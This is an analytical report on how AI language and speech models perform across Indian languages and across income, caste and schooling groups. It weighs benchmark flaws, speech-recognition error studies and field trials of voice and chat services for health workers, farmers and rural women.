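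Some translation errors make a question impossible to answer correctly. An English science question begins "Scientists consider all of the following except". If the translation drops "except", a model that understands the translated question will choose an answer marked wrong. Translation may also make two options, such as "decrease" and "remain the same", nearly identical. In genetics, RR, Rr and rr mean different things, but Indian scripts have no capital letters, so a translator that converts the letters can make all three the same.

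If a model can only guess at a faulty question with four options, its score will be:

score = valid share × true accuracy + faulty share × 25%

Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions in both English and Tamil, and a fifth of the Tamil questions are faulty in this way. It would score 90% in English and 77% in Tamil (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25). The 13-point gap would come entirely from the translation.

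The real effect is probably smaller in most of the suite. The best models average over 97% on the translated mathematics problems, and their scores vary little between languages, which would be impossible if many of the problems had become unanswerable. An untranslated English term may annoy a native speaker without changing the answer. Reviewers probably also differed in strictness, since those for Punjabi changed 82% of the items they saw and those for Odia changed 35%. The low figure for Tamil is a good reason to distrust small differences between Tamil and other languages, but it doesn't show that half the Tamil questions give wrong results.

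Tests written in India have faults too. When the suite's makers audited the original MILU, they removed 3,567 questions, most of them incomplete, and repaired 751 more. Some questions referred to a missing chart. The three models they ran on both versions scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher on the cleaned one, and gained most in the languages with the most faults.

In IndicIFEval the errors were in the checking program. In 2,171 cases it did not enforce the stated instruction, so a wrong answer could pass. In another 379, where it had to count how often a letter appeared, it replaced Indian letters with random Latin ones, so a correct answer could fail. The suite uses a repaired version. The February scores come from the original version, and the remaining gap of two to four points between Hindi and English in the best models is small enough for such errors to matter.

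A test score can be meaningless if a program's translations and the reference translations are in different scripts. IndicTrans2, AI4Bharat's translation program, scored 1.0 out of 100 for translating into Manipuri. It writes Manipuri in the Meitei script, but the reference translations are in the Bengali script, so the scoring program found almost no matches.

Published results can also contain errors that readers cannot correct. In their own tests of IndicQuest v2, Jain and colleagues report that Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English, while Sarvam 30B scored about ten points lower in Hindi than in English on the same questions. But a smaller Gemma model marked the answers. The 31B model's reported scores in six other languages, including Tamil and Odia, also don't match any whole number of right answers out of the 233 art questions, so they are best left out of comparisons.

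Very small tests can produce differences between languages by chance. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a pilot by India's IT ministry, asked about five questions in each of 16 languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% in English and 60% in Gujarati. A model that could answer 40% of questions in every language would get all five wrong in about one language in 13. The ministry describes the results as preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per task.

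### Translated and local questions

Even a perfect translation of an American test would test American knowledge. It could show whether a model handles school biology equally well in English and Marathi, but not whether the model knows when to sow cotton in Vidarbha or how to appeal against a cancelled ration card. Translated tests also tend to overstate the knowledge of a model that learned its facts in English, because they cover facts that English text contains.

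The suite's results suggest that skill in mathematics and knowledge of India are only loosely related. Sarvam 30B is within about two points of Gemma 4 31B on the translated mathematics problems but 25 points behind it on facts about India in Indian languages. In *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), a test of Indian agriculture, law, finance and traditional medicine, more than 29 models did consistently better in English than in Hindi. Poorer users of a public helpline are likely to ask about these subjects, so this gap matters more to them than the one in competition mathematics.

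Local questions differ between languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its questions were harder. The prompts in the other half of IndicIFEval come from text originally written in each language. GPT-5 passed 78% of them in Hindi and 71% in Malayalam, but Jayakumar and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores because the prompts have nothing in common.

One way to avoid this is to write questions about India and then translate them into every language, as Jain and colleagues did. The method still depends on good translation, and it favours facts in national textbooks over those known only in one district.

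### Smaller languages

*IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on smaller languages. It tested 20 models on over 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, taken from the national exam for university teaching posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 58%, followed by GPT-5 with 45%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
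|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 1,541 million | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Gujarati | 934 million | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Maithili | 14 million | 54.0% | 43.4% |
| Konkani | 2.8 million | 48.4% | 39.0% |
| Santali | 0.8 million | 52.9% | 40.4% |
| Bodo | 0.8 million | 48.1% | 31.6% |
| Dogri | 0.6 million | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| Rajasthani | Not listed | 66.6% | 44.6% |

Allowing for guesses makes the differences clearer. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest from four options, the share it knows is:

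share known = (score − 25) ÷ 75

By this estimate, GPT-5 could answer 31% of the questions in Marathi, 28% in Dogri and only 9% in Bodo. Dogri and Rajasthani are related to Hindi, so training on Hindi text may help models with both. Bodo uses the same script as Hindi but is unrelated to it.

The scores only loosely follow the amount of text available in each language. Both models did better in Dogri than in Gujarati, which has over 1,500 times as many words in FineWeb2. Each language has its own exam, mostly about its own literature, and the Gujarati exam may be harder. The models date from 2025, and the researchers turned off or limited reasoning in some of them, so current models could do considerably better. A model's answer to a question about a Bodo poet is also a poor guide to whether it can explain a vaccination schedule in Bodo.

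Translation is a more practical test. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat chose software to translate their training text, they compared programs on the same English sentences. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a human translation and are most reliable for comparing programs within one language.

| From English into | Hindi | Maithili | Bodo | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 27.8 |
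| Sarvam-Translate | 57.3 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.5 | 43.1 | 19.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 52.1 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The four programs scored similarly in Hindi. In Bodo, Gemma scored less than half as much as the two specialist translators, and Qwen produced almost nothing usable. Gemma is one of the strongest models in the suite, so a high average across widely spoken languages is a very poor guide to performance in Bodo. An operator could probably serve Bodo speakers better with a general model and a specialist translator than with the general model alone.

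Other tests in small languages tend to cover one narrow task. In *MaiBERT*, Yadav, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a small Maithili model that sorted news articles by subject with 87% accuracy. *SentiMaithili* (2025) tests whether a model can tell positive Maithili text from negative and give a reason for its answer. Neither paper tests whether a chatbot can answer a Maithili speaker's question.

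Developers also choose different tests, which makes their models hard to compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that no test of Indian languages had become a common standard among Indian developers. Sarvam published a MILU score for its 30B model but not for its 105B model, and another company, Krutrim, used a different test. Ten of the 12 organisations that the government supports to build such models had published no or almost no standard results in the areas surveyed. Agarwal and Jain point out that some of these models may be unfinished, so missing scores are not evidence of poor quality.

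Languages outside the schedule are missing from most of this evidence. Rajasthani is the only one in IndicParam, and IndicIFEval has none. Bhojpuri and Magahi, which together have more speakers than Gujarati, are in neither. Some unscheduled languages could already be tested with *IndicGenBench* (2024), which includes professional translations into Awadhi, Chhattisgarhi, Haryanvi, Marwari and several others. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat took their translation test from this collection but reported results only for scheduled languages.

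The best models' scores in typed Hindi are now within a few points of their English scores on most of these tests, and the gap is shrinking in other large languages too. It remains wide in Bodo and Santali, even though both are scheduled languages. The tests don't cover Gondi or Bhili, so they don't measure how well models work for speakers of those languages who don't know a larger one well.

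## Comparisons by income and education

Tests that compare languages cannot show whether software works equally well for rich and poor speakers of one language. A handful of Indian studies now compare speakers of the same language by income, schooling or caste, mostly for speech recognition.

### Income, age and gender in Voice of India

The most direct evidence on income comes from Voice of India, the test of recorded phone conversations. Bhogale and colleagues found only small differences in error rates between income groups when averaged over the test's languages. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, the groups differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Sarvam Audio gets 13.9% of words wrong on average across the 15 languages, so a gap of the full 2 points would add about one error for every seven it already makes.

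People on higher incomes get slightly more errors, which is the opposite of what critics would expect. The researchers suggest that these speakers use more complex language, for example by mixing two languages in one utterance (code-mixing).

In later figures from the same test, Sarvam Audio got 10.1% of English loanwords wrong across eight languages, compared with an overall error rate of 8.4%, according to Josh Talks. As a rough check, suppose English words make up 20% of a rich speaker's words and 5% of a poor speaker's. The extra English would add only about 0.25 percentage points to the rich speaker's error rate. With Microsoft's software, which is much worse at loanwords, it would add about 0.8 points. Code-mixing would matter more if an English word also made the words around it harder to recognise.

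The results by age are similar. Error rates were higher for speakers aged 18 to 22 than for those over 45, although young Indians have had more schooling. The younger speakers may also mix in more English, but recruitment is another possible reason. A 60-year-old who records conversations on an online platform is probably better educated than most people of that age, and may speak something closer to the standard language.

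Josh Talks reports roughly a fifth more errors for men than for women "on the same content", but the conversations were unscripted, so men and women did not say the same things. Josh Talks thinks the most likely cause is training data with too many women's voices, but this is a guess.

### Who took part and which recordings remained

Voice of India probably understates any disadvantage for poorer callers. Everyone in it used an online recording platform, so its low-income group includes only poor people comfortable using one. Josh Talks says it verified speakers' age bands, genders and districts but does not list income, so the income figures are probably self-reported.

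Software then removed speech that seemed to be in the wrong language, which could include strong rural dialects. It also removed segments entirely in English, which probably came more often from better-off speakers. These two filters could skew the income comparison in opposite directions.

The sound-quality filter is more likely to hide a class gap. It removed most of the noisiest audio, leaving only 3% to 7% of each language's recordings below a set quality score. In the remaining Hindi recordings, most systems still made 1.6 to 1.9 times as many errors in the noisiest quarter as in the clearest, according to Josh Talks.

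A hypothetical example shows how much the filter could matter. Suppose that a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in clear calls and 9% in noisy ones, whoever is speaking, and that poorer callers more often have cheap handsets or noisy surroundings.

| | Richer callers | Poorer callers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are noisy | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Error rate, all calls | 5.8% | 7.0% | 1.2 points |
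| Error rate after removing nine in ten noisy calls | 5.1% | 5.4% | 0.3 points |

Removing most of the noisy calls hides about three-quarters of the gap, even though the software treats every voice alike. It is unclear whether poorer Indians call with worse audio. Bhogale and colleagues mention device type among the factors they analysed but give no error rates by device.

### Speakers without schooling

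*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test whose recruiters found speakers in the field instead of through an online platform. They recorded 43 hours of speech from about 5,100 people in 356 districts, covering all 22 scheduled languages, and chose speakers to vary in age, gender, occupation, education and region. The test also has 56 hours of audio from internet videos, but the comparisons between groups of speakers depend on the field recordings.

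Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was more than 5 points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems in the comparison showed little or no gap. A helpline operator's choice of supplier could therefore determine whether its system is as accurate for callers with no schooling as for graduates.

Part of Gemini's gap may come from the kind of speech in the recordings. Speakers read sentences aloud, answered prompts in their own words and held phone conversations. Gemini got about 22% of words wrong in read speech and nearly 39% in conversation. People who never went to school often cannot read, so they probably supplied fewer read sentences. If their recordings had 30 percentage points less reading and 30 points more conversation than the graduates' recordings, that alone would produce a gap of about 5 points (0.3 × 17). The paper does not mention adjusting for this. But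 the other systems also did much worse on conversation, and they showed hardly any gap by schooling.

The researchers also have ties to the systems that did best. Two of the six work at Sarvam AI, and the other four are at IIT Madras, where AI4Bharat developed IndicConformer. IndicConformer had the lowest error rates, which varied by less than 2 points with age, gender or type of area. The team recruited speakers the same way AI4Bharat had for IndicVoices, an earlier speech collection, and cites the IndicVoices paper as its source for IndicConformer. The model was therefore probably trained on recordings very similar to the team's own.

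### Patients in a psychiatric hospital

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition on 162 interviews between patients and their doctors or therapists. The interviews took place at a hospital that offers free treatment to poorer people, who make up most of its patients. Staff recorded them on Android phones in wards and outpatient rooms, so the sound is closer to everyday conditions than in most tests.

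The researchers compared groups using Sarvam's Saarika 2.5, which marks when each word was spoken. It got 39.0% of words wrong in Hindi, compared with 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate system they tried.

| Saarika's word error rate | Patient is not a graduate | Patient is a graduate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 39.4% | 37.1% | 2.3 points |
| Kannada | 54.3% | 48.9% | 5.4 points |
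| English | 31.9% | 32.8% | −0.9 points |
| All interviews | 43.2% | 37.6% | 5.6 points |

More than half of the overall gap between patients with and without a degree comes from the language of the interview. The patient was a graduate in about two-thirds of the English interviews but in less than a quarter of the Hindi and Kannada ones, and the software made the fewest errors in English. Within the three languages, the gap averages only 2.3 points, and in English it slightly favours patients without a degree. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would greatly overestimate how much schooling matters among speakers of the same language.

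The true gaps within each language may be larger than reported, however. In Hindi, Saarika got 56.2% of patients' words wrong, yet its error rate was below 40% for both education groups. The figures by education therefore seem to cover the whole interview, including the doctor's speech, which would dilute any effect of the patient's schooling.

The speech recognition software Saarika got 50.5% of doctors' words wrong, compared with 56.8% of patients' words. Doctors are better educated than most of their patients, but this is weak evidence of a class gap, because only seven doctors and therapists took part and a patient may be ill, hesitant or further from the microphone. Whatever the cause, a hospital using the software would get a less accurate record of what patients say than of what doctors say.

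The study also gives reason for caution about the finding on gender in Voice of India, because Saarika made more errors for women than for men in Hindi (56.2% against 46.5%) but fewer in Kannada (49.9% against 59.8%).

### Caste among university lecturers

The evidence on caste comes from lectures in English. Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates*, checked automatic captions for 9,860 online lectures by 332 academics at India's top technical institutes. They divided the lecturers into "reserved" castes (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes) and everyone else.

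YouTube's captions had a median error rate of 13.8% for lecturers from reserved castes and 14.6% for other lecturers. OpenAI's Whisper had rates of 11.4% and 11.9%. The researchers conclude that there was no real disparity by caste, and any difference slightly favoured the historically disadvantaged groups.

However, the researchers used a program to infer the lecturers' castes from their names instead of asking them. When they checked 50 of its results, 80% were right. This error rate is a serious problem because the program put only 27% of the lecturers in reserved castes. If it misclassified both groups at the same rate, only about a third of the lecturers it labelled "reserved" really were. The real gap between the two groups could then be about three times as large as the measured one, though in the same direction.

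The lecturers also had similar jobs and many years of schooling, so the study comes close to holding class fixed while caste varies. It suggests that caste makes little difference to speech recognition among highly educated people speaking English. It does not show how well software recognises Hindi spoken by a Dalit farm labourer.

### Rich states with high error rates

Official income and literacy figures exist for every state, but comparing states may not make up for the lack of data on individuals. Voice of India found far more errors in Kerala than in the Hindi belt, although Kerala's income per head is about three times that of Uttar Pradesh and more than four times that of Bihar. Kerala also had the highest literacy rate of any state in the 2011 census.

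Bhogale and colleagues found a similar pattern in the *Vimarsha* recordings. The districts below are among those they singled out, mostly for very high or very low error rates, so these districts are not typical of their states.

| State | Literacy in 2011 | IndicConformer's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 94% | Kollam 46.7%, Kottayam 45.3% |
| Gujarat | 78% | Bharuch 4.6%, Gandhinagar 8.9% |
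| West Bengal | 76% | Hooghly 5.4% |
| Karnataka | 75% | Koppal 54.9%, Dharwad 47.6%, Hassan 18.2% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 68% | Shahjahanpur 7.7% |
| Bihar | 62% | Araria 34.5%, Gaya 14.2% |

A state's wealth is a poor predictor of how well speech recognition works there. People in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states, benefit from Hindi's status and plentiful recordings, while Malayalam's long words raise error rates in prosperous Kerala. But error rates are low in Gujarat, which is fairly rich, and high in Araria, a very poor part of Bihar.

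Karnataka allows a comparison within one state and, for the most part, one language. Error rates in the northern districts were more than 35 points higher than in some southern ones. Poverty alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Koppal is in a northern region that the constitution singles out for development aid, but Dharwad, a well-off university city also in the north, had a rate nearly as high. The researchers suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has shaped the way northerners speak Kannada. The test has only about ten Kannada speakers per district, so a few unusual voices could also account for part of the difference.

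State averages can show the opposite of the pattern among individuals. Suppose a system gets 26% of words wrong for poor people and 20% for rich people in Kerala, but 8% and 4% in Uttar Pradesh. If one-fifth of the speakers in Kerala and three-fifths of those in Uttar Pradesh are poor, the state averages will be 21.2% and 6.4%. Comparing these averages would suggest that poverty goes with fewer errors, although the system makes more errors for poor people than for rich people in both states.

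### Class in British and American English

Research on class is scarce outside India too. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the main archive of language technology papers and found only about 20 that did more than mention class in passing. Most of these used one or two measures, such as income, and some had only averages for a region or country. One reason for the scarcity is that a survey can record gender with a single question, while Cercas Curry and colleagues estimate that measuring class accurately takes at least four, on subjects many people consider private.

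*Classist Tools* (Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues, 2024) avoided these questions by using fictional characters. The researchers collected 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 American and British films and television shows, and labelled each by the class of its main characters. Three speech recognisers made fewer errors on American shows about richer characters, and also on American shows about white characters.

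The researchers could not reliably tell which character was speaking, so they scored whole episodes. This makes it hard to separate class from other differences between the shows. *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, the only American show in the collection about well-off Black characters, is a studio comedy, while *The Wire*, one of the shows about poorer Black characters, has many street scenes. The difference in sound between a studio and a street could by itself affect the scores.

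They also tested how predictable language models found the dialogue, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 300 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. For white characters in American shows, average perplexity was 275 for the lower class, 343 for the lower-middle, 229 for the middle, 206 for the upper-middle and 302 for the upper class. The researchers conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but upper-class dialogue had a higher average than lower-class dialogue. All the upper-class dialogue comes from one comedy, *Arrested Development*.

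The clearest examples come from grammar-correction programs, which changed lines from lower-class shows more often. In *Trainspotting*, a character says he is "off the skag", Scottish slang for having given up heroin. One program changed this to "off the grid", which is fluent English but means something different.

The study makes it plausible that, within a single language, a speaker's class affects how well software works, but it offers no estimate for India. All the dialogue is scripted and in English. Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that their class categories are Western and may not apply elsewhere.

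### What richer and poorer people ask chatbots

A chatbot that understood everyone equally well could still be more useful to some classes than others, because people use it for different things. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people, almost all in Britain and the United States, and collected 6,482 of their past requests to chatbots. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. The researchers treated steps 1 to 3 as lower class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

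Respondents of lower social class used chatbots less often than those of higher class, although nearly as many used a smartphone every day. They were more likely to chat, brainstorm or ask general questions, while higher-class respondents did more writing, coding and data analysis, and used chatbots more for work and study. The subjects they asked about also differed. In questions about money, for example, lower-class respondents asked how to reduce their debts, while upper-class respondents asked how long to invest.

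Requests from the lower class averaged 27.0 words, compared with 18.4 for the upper class. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that richer people have a wider vocabulary and so need fewer words, but they measured vocabulary and found no significant difference. They did not test whether one group got better answers than the other.

The most useful finding for India is that better-off people more often asked for summaries and mathematical problems, which are easier to mark against a known answer than general conversation and advice. Indian tests of language models also rely heavily on exam questions and mathematics, so they may be better at measuring what educated users want than what a labourer would ask.

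The figures are unlikely to apply to Indian users, who often have to choose which language to write in. The respondents were native English speakers on a paid survey website, and the researchers warn that some may have used a chatbot to invent their "past" requests.

### How models respond to a stated background

A model can interpret a request correctly and still treat people differently because of information it has about them. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tests this by having language models explain mathematical and entrance-exam problems to imaginary students. The students differ only in their stated background, which includes caste, college and the language they were taught in at school.

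The language of schooling had the strongest effect on how complex the explanations were. GPT-4o and Qwen-32B gave all their most complex explanations to students from English-medium schools and all their simplest to those taught in Hindi or a regional language. Even at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which choose their undergraduates through a very hard examination, students from Hindi- or regional-medium schools got explanations about 2.6 school grades simpler than their English-medium classmates did.

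The models seem to have treated schooling in Hindi as a sign of lower ability, even though students at these institutes have already shown a strong grasp of mathematics and nobody in the experiment asked for easier material. That would disadvantage capable students from Hindi-medium schools, whether their families are poor or rich. A simpler explanation is not necessarily worse, however, and a student who finds English difficult might prefer one.

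Real students seldom tell a chatbot which language they were taught in, so the effect in practice depends on whether models infer it from the way people write. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance, could help separate the effect of a stated identity from that of the language a person writes in. The audit states the same identity in English, as in "I am from the Bhojpuri community", and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, so any difference in a model's advice between the two versions would be due to the language and not the community.

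## Field studies of services for people with little schooling

Software that transcribes an unschooled speaker accurately may still be useless to that person, for instance because it needs a smartphone. In field studies, researchers give people a working service and record what they do with it. The Indian studies cover health workers, farmers and rural women. Most are small, and most come from organisations that helped build the service.

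India had services for people who struggle to read long before chatbots. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from as early as 2006 in which pictures and speech drew in people with little literacy. Kilkari, which phones mothers with recorded health messages, has reached more than 10 million subscribers, according to *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026). Services that needed a reply usually had callers press keys. In a 2010 study of Avaaj Otalo, a phone forum for small farmers, users preferred pressing keys to using poor speech recognition. But in a 2009 study in Pakistan, people completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech service than with keys, whether or not they could read well. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) notes that keypad menus are also slow, because callers have to listen to every option in order and cannot review what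 they heard.

### One question through a voice service

Newer services let callers ask questions in their own words. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of such a call, drawing on five farm-advice services in Bihar and Kenya. Most of these services translate each question into English, because most good farming manuals are in English.

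Suppose a farmer in Bihar asks in Hindi how to grow mushrooms. The wording below is invented, but Collis and colleagues report the error.

| Stage | No errors | One early error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | *mushraum* (mushroom) | *machchharon* (mosquitoes) |
| Translation into English | How do I grow mushrooms? | How do I grow mosquitoes? |
| Search of farming manuals, then an answer | Advice on mushrooms | Something about mosquitoes |
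| Translation back into Hindi | Accurate | Accurate |
| Synthetic speech | Clear | Clear |

In the right-hand column, an error at the first stage gives the farmer a useless answer even though every later stage works correctly. Errors can also start at a later stage, such as translation. *Dhaan*, the Hindi for paddy, has more than one spelling, and two of the best translation programs sometimes mistake it for the word for money. Both mistakes happened even in Hindi, on words that matter mostly to farmers.

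A rough calculation shows how errors add up. Suppose that three words in a question matter, that each is equally likely to be wrong, and that each of the four later stages preserves the meaning 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − word error rate)³ × 0.95⁴

The lowest word error rates in Voice of India's August results were 3.5% for Hindi and 13.3% for Bhojpuri. At those rates, the chance of a correct answer is 73% in Hindi and 53% in Bhojpuri. The 95% used in this calculation is made up for illustration, and applying it to both languages probably makes the Bhojpuri result look better than it should. Collis and colleagues found that even where the separate programs exist for such languages, they often work too badly together to offer to the public.

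A language model can sometimes correct an error made earlier in the system. In Ramjee and colleagues' study, a health worker asked about a baby's slow breathing, and the software wrote *saas* (mother-in-law) instead of *saans* (breath). The language model replied that there seemed to be a translation error and answered the question about breathing.

Dalmia and colleagues measured how errors build up in FormBharo, a phone agent that asks low-income mothers the questions on an enrolment form for a pregnancy and infant care programme. The team is piloting it in rural Maharashtra with the charity ARMMAN, and tested it on 960 simulated calls in Hindi. The language model they chose filled in every field correctly from perfect transcripts, but got 92.5% of fields right when it used transcripts from their chosen speech recogniser. Each call has eight to eleven answers, so if the errors fell at random,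 roughly half the forms would contain at least one. A wrong digit in a phone number could cut a mother off from the programme.

Given perfect transcripts, one model got 96% of individual answers right. Its errors were numbers in the wrong format, which a simple program converted, so the finished forms had no errors. Real callers will probably cause more errors than the test did, because they hesitate, correct themselves and give incomplete answers, while the test recordings come from five women reading complete, scripted answers. The published results include no calls from the pilot.

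Each stage also takes time. A caller in Collis and colleagues' Kenyan example waits five to eight seconds for a reply. One of the five teams cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from about four minutes to just under ten seconds.

### Which barriers speech removes

A person with little schooling may face several separate barriers to using such a service. Speech fully removes only the first of these.

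| Barrier | Effect of offering speech |
|---|---|
| Reading and typing | Removes it, if no step needs the screen |
| Language variety | Helps only if the software recognises how the person speaks |
| The phone and its owner | A phone line works without a smartphone, but the caller still needs a phone |
| Cost and time | Remains, and audio uses more data than text |
| Checking the answer | Can get harder, because the caller has nothing to reread |

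### Reading and typing

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village women whom the government pays by the task to help families use health services. It answers medical questions in Hindi, by text or voice. Ramjee and colleagues gave it to 20 ASHAs in Salumbar, Rajasthan, for 107 days in 2024. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft Research or at Khushi Baby, the charity that helped to build the chatbot.

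The ASHAs typed 14% of their 1,761 messages, spoke 27%, and sent the other 59% by tapping follow-up questions that the chatbot suggested. Tapping avoids typing, but people have to read the suggestions first. Most of these users could do so easily. Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, only three had less than a tenth-grade education, and six had degrees. The study is therefore good evidence that people who can read often prefer not to type Hindi, but weak evidence about people who cannot read. Use was also very uneven, as one woman sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total, and two sent none.

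*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) surveyed 315 married women in four rural districts of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar in late 2025. Of these women, 38% had never been to school and another 44% had only primary education. Volunteers gave each woman the same ten questions in one of six ways.

| Method | Average share of questions answered |
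|---|---|
| Volunteer reads from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page, answers tapped | 68% |
| Automated phone call, plain voice | 74% |
| Automated call with slower speech and reassurance | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address and murmurs of "hmm" | 89% |

The result for paper is surprising, because a volunteer read every question aloud, so reading cannot have been the obstacle. The later questions were about periods, contraception and who decides whether to have another child, and women may have found them easier to answer by phone than in front of a local volunteer. If so, some of the gain from the automated calls came from privacy, not from removing the need to read.

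Maurya did not assign the methods at random, and only three or four volunteers handled each one, so differences between villages or volunteers could explain part of the gap. Maurya also counted answers without checking whether they were true, and did not tell the women that the caller was an AI. Some might have hung up if they had known. The phone software had an easier task than a helpline does, because it only had to match each reply to a short list of options.

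### Local speech, phones and money

Local health workers chose the Hindi voices for Maurya's calls as the closest to the way people spoke. Two of the four districts, Darbhanga and Madhubani, are in the Maithili-speaking part of Bihar, but the published results do not separate the states, so they cannot show whether Maithili speakers dropped out more often. ASHABot's users all knew Hindi, and 16 of the 18 interviewed also knew Mewari, a language of southern Rajasthan. Even so, people who tested an early version found its Hindi "too pure", and the team switched translation programs.

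The phone itself can be a barrier. ASHAs valued being able to reread ASHABot's answers, but many regularly had to delete their chats because their phones were full. Khushi Baby had supplied those phones and was paying for the women's mobile data, which most villagers would have to buy themselves. Fewer than half of rural women own a phone, and someone who borrows her husband's may not want to leave a question about contraception in his WhatsApp history. Collis and colleagues found ordinary phone lines indispensable for reaching women and older farmers. They recommend offering an app as well, because it can show pictures of a crop disease.

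A later study suggests that people may stop using a service once a trial ends. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, interviewed 20 ASHAs from 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. Nineteen had heard of ASHABot, which they knew by its WhatsApp name, ASHA Saheli, but none had used it in the past month. When asked when she had last used it, one replied that "there is so much load of work on us" and listed the digital reports she had to file. Another said that ASHAs did not have enough money to use WhatsApp to give people information. When the researchers demonstrated a new training chatbot, network failures disrupted four of the 20 sessions.

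These may not be the same women as in 2024, so the two studies do not measure a decline. Finding no users in a sample of 20 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about one in seven. But during the 2024 trial a field worker regularly phoned the participants to help and encourage them, and few services could afford to do that for India's million or so ASHAs. The later study is therefore a better guide to ordinary use than the trial. It also comes partly from the same organisations, which had no obvious reason to make ASHABot look unpopular.

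### Noticing a mistake

Users who know what the software recorded can correct its mistakes. When ASHABot could not answer a spoken question, it displayed its transcript so that the ASHA could rephrase. A transcript helps only people who can read. A phone service could read back each answer, but this would lengthen every call. In their test, Dalmia and colleagues mark FormBharo down if its next question repeats the caller's answer, so a mother may have little chance to notice that it recorded the wrong number. They say a large-scale service would need a way for callers to confirm or correct their details.

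Wrong advice is harder to notice than a wrong transcript. Before the trial, two doctors checked samples of ASHABot's answers and rated their accuracy at 94% and 85%. In a poll during the trial, ASHAs marked 96% of answers as helpful, which suggests that they did not recognise some of the inaccurate ones. One ASHA who had accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines asked the chatbot about it. Its answer was that she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she decided that she did not need to keep visiting the families to check on them. The advice may have been sound, but she relied on it in a case where an error could have harmed a child.

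ASHABot responded to 264 questions that it had no answer and passed them to nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. The nurse-midwives agreed on an answer to only 19, after an average of more than two days. Such human backup needs staff who have time to answer.

Frequent errors can also discourage people with little experience of such tools. In *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026), teachers and facilitators reported that nearly all students ran into speech recognition errors, mostly on names and Hindi words, and found them frustrating. Only 60% of the students had ever logged into an app such as Instagram or ChatGPT.

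### Satisfied farmers and missing ones

The largest survey covers more than 800 farmers who used the five services in Bihar and Kenya. Users rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend their service. The share who answered 9 or 10 exceeded the share who answered 6 or less by 60 percentage points, compared with 40 for other digital farm services in Bihar. But a third of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford what it called for.

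*Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the Gates Foundation funded to serve farmers with low literacy and few digital skills. Yet 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or other higher qualification. The high ratings therefore come from an unusually educated group, and the paper combines the Indian and Kenyan results.

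FarmerChat, from the charity Digital Green, began as one of these five services and has grown quickly. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports that it has answered over 3 million questions in India, that about 45% of its Indian users are women, and that it costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, compared with 3,300 rupees for in-person advice. These figures do not show whether harvests improved.

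Readers can also mistake evidence from one country for evidence about another. Shortly after a quotation about farmers in India, Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* says that 70% of farmers applied FarmerChat's advice within 30 days. The figure appears to come from a survey by the research company 60 Decibels (2025), which interviewed 450 farmers, all in Kenya. The International Food Policy Research Institute is now testing FarmerChat with farmers in India as well. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* gives only preliminary observations, including that voice is particularly important for farmers with less education and that women benefit when other women introduce them to the app.

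All these surveys leave out people who never tried the service, and most miss those who gave up. Suppose 1,000 farmers hear about a helpline, 100 become regular users and 90 of those are satisfied. A survey of regular users would show 90% satisfaction, although the helpline satisfied only 9% of the farmers who had heard of it. The other 910 probably include most of those who could not read the instructions or whose words the software could not interpret.

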